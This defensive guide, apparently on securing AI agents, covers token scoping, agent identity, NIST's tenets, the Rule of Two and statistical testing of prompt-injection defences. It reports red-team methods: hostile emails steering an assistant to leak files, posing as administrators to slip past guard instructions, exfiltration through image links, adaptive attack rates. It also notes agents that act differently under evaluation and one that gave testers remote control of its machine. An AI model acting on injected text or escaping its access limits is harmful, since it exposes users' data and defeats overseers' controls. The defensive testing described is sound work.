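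1. The harness identifies the accountant and the agent separately to a token service.
2. The token service issues a token that lets the agent read Lee's folder and send mail for the next ten minutes.
3. A proxy outside the agent's environment holds the token, so the model never sees it.
4. The model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code checks the action, the file and the recipient against the policy for this task.
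5. If the call passes, the proxy adds the token and forwards the request.
6. The token service revokes the token when the task ends.

The agent's access is the overlap between the user's rights and the needs of the task:

*agent's access = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs*

The agent can't open the firm's payroll if the accountant isn't allowed to, and it opens only Lee's folder even if the accountant may open 500.

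Many services offer coarser tokens than this one. A mail provider might let an agent send either to everyone or to no one, in which case the harness has to restrict the recipients itself. NIST points to newer standards that help, such as Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program request much more specific permissions, and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to narrow the permission each time one agent passes work to another.

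The second step is the easiest to get wrong because it requires deciding what the task needs. If a model decides after reading Lee's email, a request in the email could lead it to grant more access, the weakness that Narisetty and colleagues examined in Progent. The harness should take the scope from the accountant's request or from the client file the accountant has open.

Giving an agent's token a short lifetime helps against theft, but does little if the agent itself is hijacked. A thief who finds a ten-minute token in last month's log can't use it, while a one-year key could still work. But a hijacked agent uses the token immediately, and then only the token's scope limits the damage. A technique called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a secret key so that it doesn't work from a thief's computer, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent either, because the agent is the token's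 legitimate holder.

The policy check also has to run on every call. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent continues to use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

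### An identity for each agent

People commonly let an agent log in with their password. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user, so it can't give the agent fewer permissions, and its logs don't show which of them acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. The operator can then block a misbehaving agent without locking out its user.

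A company can register its employees' agents, but a consumer service such as a shop or a bank has little control over an agent that a customer brings, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says the secure way to give an agent access will also have to be the easy way, or people will keep sharing their passwords.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to facts that a service can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. The service would check these each time the agent performs a critical operation. This should catch an agent whose code somebody has replaced. It wouldn't catch the tax-return attack, because an injected email changes neither the code nor the model, so the assistant would pass every check and still send the file.

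An identity establishes only which agent made a request. One reader commented under NIST's post that an operator can know every identity and validate every authorisation, yet still lose track of whether the agent is doing what somebody originally authorised. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a similar worry from Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, about agents that authenticate properly but whose specific intent nobody has verified. To limit what a hijacked agent can request, the operator also needs narrow permissions.

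### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and received around 650 emailed responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets shaped by those responses. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE.

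Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles' combined requirements. Each agent must have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and the operator must be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable. People must be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent's own decisions must not determine its permissions. The system must also keep a log of the agent's activity that the agent can't edit and that reveals any tampering.

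Keeping control of permissions separate from the model that chooses actions comes closest to meeting the compromised-model test. If the model can influence its own permissions, an attacker who controls the model can widen them. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

The tenets depend on one another. NIST combines four of the protections to stop a confused deputy. In the accountant's case, delegation records that the agent is working for this accountant, and least privilege confines it to Lee's folder. A policy kept separate from the agent stops the model from changing that limit, and deterministic access decisions prevent persuasive wording from affecting the result.

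Even all four can't establish whose words led the agent to make a particular call. Lee's folder might contain his tax return and his bank details. If the accountant asks the agent to send Lee one of them and a hostile email makes it send both, every check may still pass. The tenets would still protect the other 499 clients' files, which make up most of what the accountant could lose.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example builds. Respondents to the concept paper disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the post, says more of them favour extensions. A maker can meet much of the list now, because short-lived tokens and separate policy checks exist for other software.

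### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Many agents lack much simpler protections. When NVIDIA's red team managed to exploit an agent during its six months of assessments, it typically found the same four failures:

- *No access control on the agent itself.* Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorised on the company's internal network. A colleague with no right to open a file could ask an agent that had one.
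- *Tools that run arbitrary code.* A permission to run a project's tests sounds narrow, but tests are programs, and whoever writes them decides what they do. Models that review commands tend to accept these, because developers run them all day.
- *No control over outgoing network connections.*
- *Secrets in plain text.* The testers found tokens in code repositories, command histories and environment variables, which are settings that a program can read from the system around it.

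The last failure often happens when developers follow security engineers' long-standing advice to put secrets in environment variables rather than in files. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment. But if an agent can run commands, an attacker can ask it to print every variable with a single command.

The most common protection the testers found was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. They often got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of the machine it was running on.

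Based on these failures, NVIDIA recommends that an agent answer only named users and have no more access than the person asking. It also recommends that operators avoid command-line tools where they can and keep any lasting credentials in a secrets manager. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, and one of the remedies it recommends is its own sandbox. Still, agents that refused to answer unauthorised users were significantly harder to test, which suggests that an ordinary login check is worth adding before anything more elaborate.

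### The Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a rule for deciding which powers an agent may hold together. The Agents Rule of Two, which builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in a single session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a fresh session partway, it needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

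Property C is broader than the trifecta's outward communication because it includes any change the agent can make, so the rule also addresses sabotage. The maker of the email assistant could follow the rule in three ways:

| Properties | What the assistant does | What a hostile email could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reads all mail and files, but only drafts replies | A false summary, or a bad draft that the user sends |
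| A and C | Answers strangers, but sees only the message it is answering | A rude or false reply in the user's name |
| B and C | Opens files and sends mail, but reads nothing from strangers | Nothing directly, because the assistant never reads it |

Each choice removes something users want, as the middle column suggests. Fogel's objection that attacks can succeed with only two properties applies here too. For example, a hostile web page could make an agent with A and C vandalise a public wiki, and an agent with B and C could delete a database by mistake.

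The assistant's memory can also carry text written by a stranger from one session into the next. The harness has to treat that text as untrusted input, or an agent that seems to have only two properties will actually have three.

The rule's exception for human supervision is also questionable, because the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands. An agent with all three properties and an approval prompt may be much closer to an unsupervised one than the rule implies.

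### The advice of six agencies

In May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners, six agencies from five countries, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping, since dropping it may be less risky than automating it.

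Under this advice, the accountant shouldn't connect the assistant to tax returns. Many businesses will ignore it, because they often want help most with sensitive work. Following it is still the simplest way to limit the damage an agent can do, since an agent can't leak files that nobody connected to it.

The agencies then give dozens of recommendations, which look alike on the page but offer very different kinds of protection. The compromised-model test helps to sort them:

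| Recommendation | Does it hold if an attacker controls the model? |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own keys and refuse any agent not on a trusted register | Yes, if the services check the keys |
| Isolate agents and give them no write access to logs | Yes, if the isolation works |
| Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges | Yes, if code outside the model enforces it |
| Restrict tools to an approved list of versions | Yes for the list, but not for what an approved tool can do |
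| Require human approval for high-stakes actions | The agent has to wait, but the person may approve a bad action |
| Give the model a clear instruction hierarchy | No |
| Write explicit "do-not-do" rules | No, if they are only text for the model |
| Filter incoming text for injections | No |
| Have a second agent check new tasks against policy | No, because an attacker may fool it too |

The wording of a recommendation may not make clear where a safeguard should be implemented. The agencies ask for "declarative safety contracts" that agents cannot override. A maker could implement one as a rule in the harness, which would meet that requirement, or as a paragraph in the standing instructions, which would not. The two would look much the same in a compliance report.

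The agencies combine enforced limits with "do-not-do" rules because any component of an agent, AI or conventional, may fail and compromise the whole system. They recommend overlapping layers that leave no single point of failure. This is sound, since even enforced limits can have bugs, and a "do-not-do" rule is easy to add and will prevent some mistakes.

The agencies also recommend starting with little access and expanding it as evaluation allows. The evaluation would have to include attacks, since a period without incidents is weak evidence that the agent can resist them.

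### The settings that three agents start with

All these measures take work, and somebody has to do it. CISA and its partners want manufacturers to take on that burden, and a product's defaults show how much of it the maker has accepted. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw make an instructive comparison:

| Agent | Files that its commands can change | Network access for commands | Who decides on exceptions |
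|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, running locally | Those in the workspace | Blocked | The user |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Those in the current project | Blocked until somebody allows a domain | Auto mode's classifier or the user |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Any that its account on the machine can change | Open | Nobody, unless the user sets up a sandbox or approvals |

The difference partly reflects what the agents are for. Codex and Claude Code mostly work on one project at a time, which gives their makers an obvious boundary for access. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps, and its users wanted it to handle everything. OpenClaw's documentation explained how to confine it but left the choice to the user.

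Claude Code's sandbox still allows reading files outside the project, and users can turn off the protections in both coding agents.

### OpenClaw on the open internet

The AI agent OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, became popular very quickly in January 2026. Its owner can read conversations, change settings and give it orders through a control panel. That month, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, found hundreds of these panels on the internet, some of which let in anyone who visited.

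By default, the panel sensibly accepted connections only from the machine it ran on. But many owners wanted to reach their assistant from elsewhere, so they put a reverse proxy, a common program that receives outside requests and passes them on, in front of the panel. Because the proxy ran on the same machine, OpenClaw treated every visitor's connection as local, and local connections didn't require a password.

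Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted more than 21,000 reachable OpenClaw installations by 31 January. This number measures exposure, not break-ins, since a reachable panel may still require a secret token. Nobody knows the total number of installations, so we can't tell what share of owners left theirs reachable.

Not all of the owners were careless. Each had to understand how a proxy changes where a connection appears to come from, and the software didn't warn them that anything was wrong. The owner of the Mac mini got no warning either, because OpenClaw's own audit missed his readable files. A strict default did little for owners who had to bypass it for ordinary uses. The maker could have solved the problem for everyone by requiring a password for every connection, or by providing a safe way to reach the assistant from a phone.

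### The case against strict defaults

Makers can fairly reply that strict settings make an agent less useful and that annoyed users will turn them off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. NIST compares agents' constant requests for approval to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make the notifications stop.

A strict default can protect users less than a milder one if enough of them switch it off. Suppose 100 users each face one attack that would otherwise succeed. The strict default stops 90% of attacks on users who keep it, while the milder one stops 50% and nobody switches it off. If everyone keeps the strict default, it stops 90 attacks. If 45 users switch it off, it stops about 49, slightly fewer than the milder default's 50. The maker should therefore measure how many users keep a setting, as well as how well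 it works for them.

But strict limits can also reduce interruptions. Claude Code's sandbox did, because the agent can act freely within a firm outer limit. An agent should also let users make narrow exceptions. If they have to disable all checks to send one file to one new address, they will, whereas allowing that address for that task leaves the other protections on.

A maker could apply this to the email assistant by shipping it with these settings:

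- It has its own identity at the mail provider and never learns the user's password.
- It can read new mail, but opens no files until the user chooses a folder.
- It sends mail only to addresses that the user has added by hand, and drafts everything else.
- It can't run code or change its own settings.
- Each exception covers one recipient or folder and expires when the task ends.
- The user can reach it from a phone through a login that the maker provides.

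With these defaults, a stranger who takes over the model can't send a file to a new address without the user's approval. The user has to click to approve each new correspondent. The owner of a shop that hears from forty new customers a day would find that tiresome and would soon approve replies without reading them. For that shop, the maker could offer a second profile that answers strangers automatically but can't open files or other people's messages.

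## How can a practitioner tell whether a change reduced vulnerability?

When a shop owner switches to that second profile, the assistant can no longer open files, which makes theft harder, but it now answers strangers without asking, which makes false replies easier. A pharmacy with prescriptions in its files has probably gained from the switch, but a dealer who could lose a lot of money from one misquoted price may be worse off.

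To find out, the owner needs a procedure that could show the change to be a failure:

1. Name the asset and the harm.
2. List what the agent could read, change and send if an attacker fully controlled the model, both without the change and with it.
3. Write down which result would show that the change failed.
4. Try to cross the boundary from the agent's side, using dummy data and canaries.
5. Run adaptive attacks and report the number of attempts.
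6. Some weeks later, check whether the agent has gained access or autonomy.

### Schneier's five questions

In 2003, Schneier proposed a similar sequence for judging any security measure. A Harvard page about his book *Beyond Fear* gives his five questions in his own words. What assets are you trying to protect? What are the risks to them? How well does the measure reduce those risks? What other risks does it cause? What costs and trade-offs does it impose? The practitioner then judges whether the reduction in risk is worth the new risks and the costs.

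The first two steps of the procedure address Schneier's first two questions, and the next three address his third. The sixth step addresses part of his fourth, because a safeguard can encourage wider access, which is a risk. A safeguard can also create risks directly. For example, an injection filter run by another company gives that company a copy of the user's mail.

To answer the fifth question, the operator has to measure the agent's ordinary work. Narisetty and colleagues suggest recording three things alongside the attack success rate: how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

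Schneier concedes that his questions may seem trivial, but says a surprising number of people never ask the first one. He notes that protecting an aircraft, an airport and a whole transport system are different problems. The goal "protect the email assistant" is similarly vague. A more useful goal is "no stranger receives the user's tax return", which specifies an asset and a harm and which a practitioner can test.

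### What to write down before testing

Suppose the email assistant runs on a laptop under the user's own account. An attacker who controlled the model could read 12,000 messages and 3,000 files, change almost anything the user can change, and send mail to anyone. Moving the assistant to a virtual machine might reduce the readable files to the 200 in one folder while leaving access to messages and recipients unchanged. A filter wouldn't limit what a successful attacker could do, so it could help only by making attacks less likely to succeed.

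The operator should then write down what would count as failure, because, as Herley argued, people can otherwise explain away almost any result. For the virtual machine, failure might mean that a program inside it can open even one file outside the folder. For the filter, it might mean that the filter doesn't at least halve the number of tasks in which an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. The operator should also decide how much lost work is acceptable, and might, for example, plan to remove the filter if the assistant completes less than 90% of the ordinary work it did before.

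The right threshold depends on what the defence's maker claims. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence can't be considered robust if it fails against any version of their adaptive attack. That is a fair standard for a filter whose maker promises to stop attacks. If the maker promises only to make attacks harder, the operator should compare how many attempts an attacker needs with and without the filter.

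### Testing the boundary from the agent's side

A tester can log in under the agent's account, or run commands inside its sandbox, and try what an attacker would, such as opening a file outside the permitted folder, reaching an outside server, or changing the agent's own settings. The tester can also write tool calls by hand and pass them to the harness. This shows how the harness would handle calls from a model that an attacker fully controls, without the tester having to fool a model first.

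ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Leaving the model out of the test also avoids this problem, because a rule in ordinary code works the same way when it is being tested.

The test needs a harmless version of the asset. For the email assistant, the tester could create a fake tax return with a unique reference number, place it in the folder and try to send it to their own mailbox. If the number turns up there, the boundary has failed. The tester can leave the file in place as a canary. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using both people and AI systems as testers, but AI systems only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. That condition seems sensible, given that Anthropic's tests reached real companies.

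A tester should look for leaks with a different method from the one the safeguard uses. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a model three secrets in its standing instructions and tested nine configurations, some with several defences and one with none. One defence was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from those instructions. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including the runs that combined it with other defences.

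But the researchers also detected leaks by searching the answers for text from the instructions, so the code would have blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the defence and the scoring would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. Finding zero leaks is good evidence that the code worked reliably, but much weaker evidence that no secret got out. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Their attackers also typed directly to the model instead of hiding instructions in an email.

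A test can also record zero successful attacks because the attacks would have failed without the defence. In the workspace part of their Progent test, Narisetty and colleagues saw no successful attacks even with the defence off. They checked a log and found that the model had received the injected text but just answered the user's question. They also asked the agent directly to carry out the six attack goals, and it could achieve only three. Every test of a defence should include a run without the defence and a direct request for the harmful action.

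### Reporting the number of attempts

Nasr and colleagues showed that tests with fixed attacks can be badly misleading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported the same pattern with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, where attack success rose for every type of defence when the attacks adapted. An operator should therefore let the tester revise failed attacks and allow the same number of attempts with and without the safeguard.

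Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Two vendors could each truthfully quote a different one of these figures for the same model, so a success rate without the number of attempts is nearly useless to a buyer.

Short tests can make weak defences look strong. Deep and colleagues first made 250 attacks on each defence. By then, the defences that later broke had started to leak, but none had failed completely. When the researchers continued, input screening suffered a critical leak after about 390 attacks. Of the defences that eventually broke, repeating the security rules at the start and end of the prompt lasted longest, at about 2,770 attacks.

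The operator should record which model or person made the attacks, what they knew about the defence and whether they could see the results. Without this information, nobody can repeat the test fairly after the next update.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every email has the same chance *p* of success, and the results are independent, the chance that all *n* emails fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

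*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

When *n* trials produce no failures, 3/*n* is approximately the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reading about operations with no reported complications. It works well when *n* is above 30.

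With 300 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile messages would produce ten successes on average. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If the operator can accept at most one expected success per 1,000 messages, the limit has to be 0.1%, which requires 3,000 clean trials.

Comparing two systems can take even more trials. Suppose a filter reduces the attack success rate from 1% to 0.2%. In 300 trials each way, the tester would expect three successful attacks without the filter and perhaps one or none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,500 trials each way, the tester would expect 15 and 3, which would be fairly convincing.

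The tester also has to consider whether the trials are independent. Trajectory Labs' 720 clean attempts on Claude models, for example, were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario added no information, it would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two.

### When the attacker improves

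The formula also assumes that future attacks will be like the ones in the test. Attackers have good reason to use different ones, and running more trials with the old attacks doesn't solve this problem.

A recent experiment at Google DeepMind shows how large the error can be. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated tasks. In each, an injected text was meant to make a model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when the user wanted to book a tutoring session. Groups of AI agents wrote the injections and revised them after seeing the results.

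The researchers first used three of Google's weaker models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. With up to 150 attempts per task, none succeeded in any of the 100 tasks. (A second set of results in the paper gives Argon's resistance to one of these attackers as 99.1%.) An operator who saw zero successes in 100 tasks might use the rule of three to conclude that at most 3% of such tasks were vulnerable.

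Then the researchers used Argon itself as the attacker. It succeeded in 13 of the 100 tasks within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The defending model was the same throughout. The 3% limit held for attackers like the three weaker models, but not for a stronger one.

These figures don't measure how often an attack emailed by a stranger would succeed against a Google product. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the model, and the attackers could see how the model responded to each attempt. The actions were also harmless, so the model couldn't refuse them as dangerous. But the pattern still matters to anyone relying on a test that found no successful attacks, because the next attacker may have a better model than the tester did.

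A test result should have a date because it can become outdated. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Operators should repeat the test attacks when they change the model, tools or filter, and when much stronger models become available to attackers.

### Access that grows afterwards

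ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an organisation that gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to handle purchasing. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments under the agent's identity.

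To catch this sort of growth, the operator can repeat the second step after a month or two and compare the lists. The new list should include every connected folder and account, every permitted recipient and every action that no longer needs approval. The operator can also record how long the agent usually works before somebody checks on it.

To judge whether the system is safer than it was, the operator has to consider all the access the agent has now, whatever the reason for adding it. If the user's list of permitted recipients has grown from 40 addresses to 400, an attacker has ten times as many accounts to try to take over.

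### Three changes to the email assistant

Suppose the user's main worry is that a stranger will get the tax return. The maker considers three changes. One moves the assistant to a virtual machine that holds a single folder, including the tax return, and can connect only to the mail provider. Another adds an injection filter. The third has the harness allow mail only to addresses that the user has chosen. The table shows what each would do on its own:

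| What a hostile email could cause | Virtual machine | Filter | Chosen recipients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant installs malicious software on the laptop | Closes | Makes less likely | Leaves |
| It opens a file outside the folder | Closes | Makes less likely | Leaves |
| It uploads a file to the attacker's server | Closes | Makes less likely | Leaves |
| It mails a file to a stranger | Leaves, for files in the folder | Makes less likely | Closes |
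| It mails a file to the wrong person on the user's list | Leaves, for files in the folder | Makes less likely | Leaves |
| It gives the user a false summary | Leaves | Makes less likely | Leaves |

The virtual machine closes three paths, and the filter helps a little on every path. The recipient rule closes only one, but that path is the simplest way to steal the tax return. Counting rows would undervalue the rule, which is why the procedure starts by naming the harm. The rule doesn't stop the upload to an attacker's server, so the maker should combine it with the virtual machine. Together they close the first four paths, and the filter can make the last two less likely.

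To check the virtual machine, a tester inside it tries to read a file on the laptop, contact an outside server and mail the fake tax return to a test mailbox. If the virtual machine works, the first two attempts fail but the email still goes through, so the virtual machine doesn't prevent the harm the user named.

The filter takes the longest to test because the tester has to run adaptive attacks with it on and off. The result is only an estimate, and a better attacker could prove it wrong.

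The tester checks the recipient rule by sending tool calls straight to the harness. Sending the same forbidden call 300 times adds very little, because the code should return the same result each time. The tester should instead try many different ways of reaching a forbidden address.

Schneier on Security's *Beyond Fear*, a review on Schneier's website, quotes his warning that words like "always" and "never" contribute to bad security decisions. "The assistant never mails a file to a stranger" is exactly that kind of claim, so the maker should look hard for exceptions:

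- The harness may check the main recipient but not the people copied in, or the assistant may be able to send text another way, for instance in a calendar invitation.
- An address on the list may belong to a mailing list that strangers can join, or to a colleague whose account an attacker has taken over.
- The assistant could send a colleague a message containing an image whose web address includes text from the tax return. If the colleague's mail program loads the image, the attacker's server receives the text.
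- The assistant, or the mail provider, may be able to add addresses to the list.
- A stranger may persuade the user to add an address by hand.

The maker can fix most of these in code, for example by checking every recipient field, allowing only plain text and keeping the list where the assistant can't change it. Code can't reliably detect that a colleague's account has been taken over or that the user has been deceived. For those cases, the user can keep the tax return out of the folder, or require a second person to approve messages with sensitive attachments.

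### Weak signals and stronger evidence

Operators often judge a change by signs that are easy to notice. Each of these has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| Weak signal | What else could explain it | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed a security audit | The audit didn't cover the weak point, as with the readable files on the Mac mini | Somebody tried to open a forbidden file from the agent's account and failed |
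| The agent asks for approval less often | Somebody turned the prompts off or allowed too much | A new list of permissions is no wider than the old one |
| The agent has its own machine | The machine is logged in to the user's accounts | A list of every file and account the machine can reach |
| Nobody knows of an incident | Nobody attacked, or nobody noticed | Planted attacks failed, and the monitoring reported them |

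These four signals have some value. An audit can find real mistakes, and a separate machine can reduce the damage considerably. But all four could be present while the most important attack path stays open.

According to an SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos, sandboxing is off by default in most programs used to run agents. A team's claim that it uses a sandbox is therefore weak evidence of reduced vulnerability until someone has checked that the sandbox is on and tested what can leave it.

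The absence of incidents is probably the most persuasive weak signal. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An agent's operator would ask how well the monitoring detects successful attacks and how many attacks the agent faced.

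The upper limit that the rule of three gives for the attack success rate depends on how many attacks arrived and what share of successful ones the monitoring would detect. Suppose 300 hostile emails arrive and the operator notices no successful attacks. If the monitoring would detect every successful attack, the upper limit is 1%. If it would detect only half, the limit is 2%. If no hostile emails arrived, the quiet period provides no evidence about the defence.

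Near misses can help when incidents are rare. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss in this setting as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. An operator of an email assistant could extend the idea to prompt injection and count how often the model proposed a message to an unknown address and the harness blocked it. A rising count might mean more attacks, or only that the user is hearing from more new customers, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked messages to find out.

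### How many attacks are out there?

To tell whether a year with few or no incidents is evidence of better security, an operator needs a rough estimate of how many attacks to expect. Little public data exists on this. In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on ordinary web pages, using an archive that collects two to three billion pages each month.

The researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as instructions addressed to any AI that reads the page. Most matches were harmless because they came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to flag the texts that seemed out of place, and people checked the results.

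Many of the remaining injections were either pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Others were meant to keep AI agents away from a site, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the agent delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the malicious ones unsophisticated and didn't find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

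The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If attacks on a particular agent grew at the same rate and nothing else changed, its expected loss would also rise by 32%. A safeguard would have to cut the chance that an attack succeeds by about 24% to return the expected loss to its original level.

The study can't show whether any particular agent faces that increase. Google's post doesn't give the number of malicious pages, and a page matters only if an agent visits it. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could miss attacks that don't use familiar phrases. The study didn't cover email, so the maker of the email assistant can't use it to estimate how many hostile messages the assistant will receive.

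The maker can still use the study to consider changes in exposure. If an update lets the assistant open links in messages, anyone who can publish a web page and get a link into the mailbox can now try to direct it. The operator should add that path to the list, even if the filter and the recipient rule haven't changed. The low skill Google saw in attacks may partly explain why the best-known injection cases are still demonstrations by researchers, as SC Media points out. That low skill doesn't show that agents could resist a skilled attacker, and Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated soon.

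### What a small team can check

A small company may reasonably object that it can't run thousands of adaptive attacks or hire a red team. It doesn't need to do so to learn a great deal. Several of the most informative checks need only ordinary computer skills:

1. Look at the settings and confirm that the sandbox is on.
2. Log in under the agent's account, or use its sandbox, and try to open a private file and contact an outside website.
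3. List every folder, account and tool the agent can use, and remove those it doesn't need.
4. Ask the assistant to send a fake confidential file to a test address outside the company.
5. Put a reminder in the calendar to repeat the list in three months.

The fourth check is especially useful because the tester doesn't have to know how to write an injection. If the assistant sends the file and nothing outside the model stops it, an attacker who controlled the model could probably send a real one. The result is harder to interpret if the harness gives the user's own requests more authority than text from an email, as CaMeL does. The team should look for a block by the harness rather than a refusal by the model, since another wording might get past the model.

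These checks might take an afternoon for a simple agent. They wouldn't find a subtle bug in a virtual machine or measure how well a filter resists an expert. For that, the team has to rely on the maker or an outside tester. Before believing the result, the team can ask how many attempts the attackers made on each task, whether they could adapt to the defence, how often they succeeded with the defence off, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed with it on.

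Few small companies can find out how a classifier will perform against future attackers. A team that can't get good answers about its filter should therefore give it little credit and choose limits it can test itself, such as a block on messages to forbidden addresses, which almost anyone can check.
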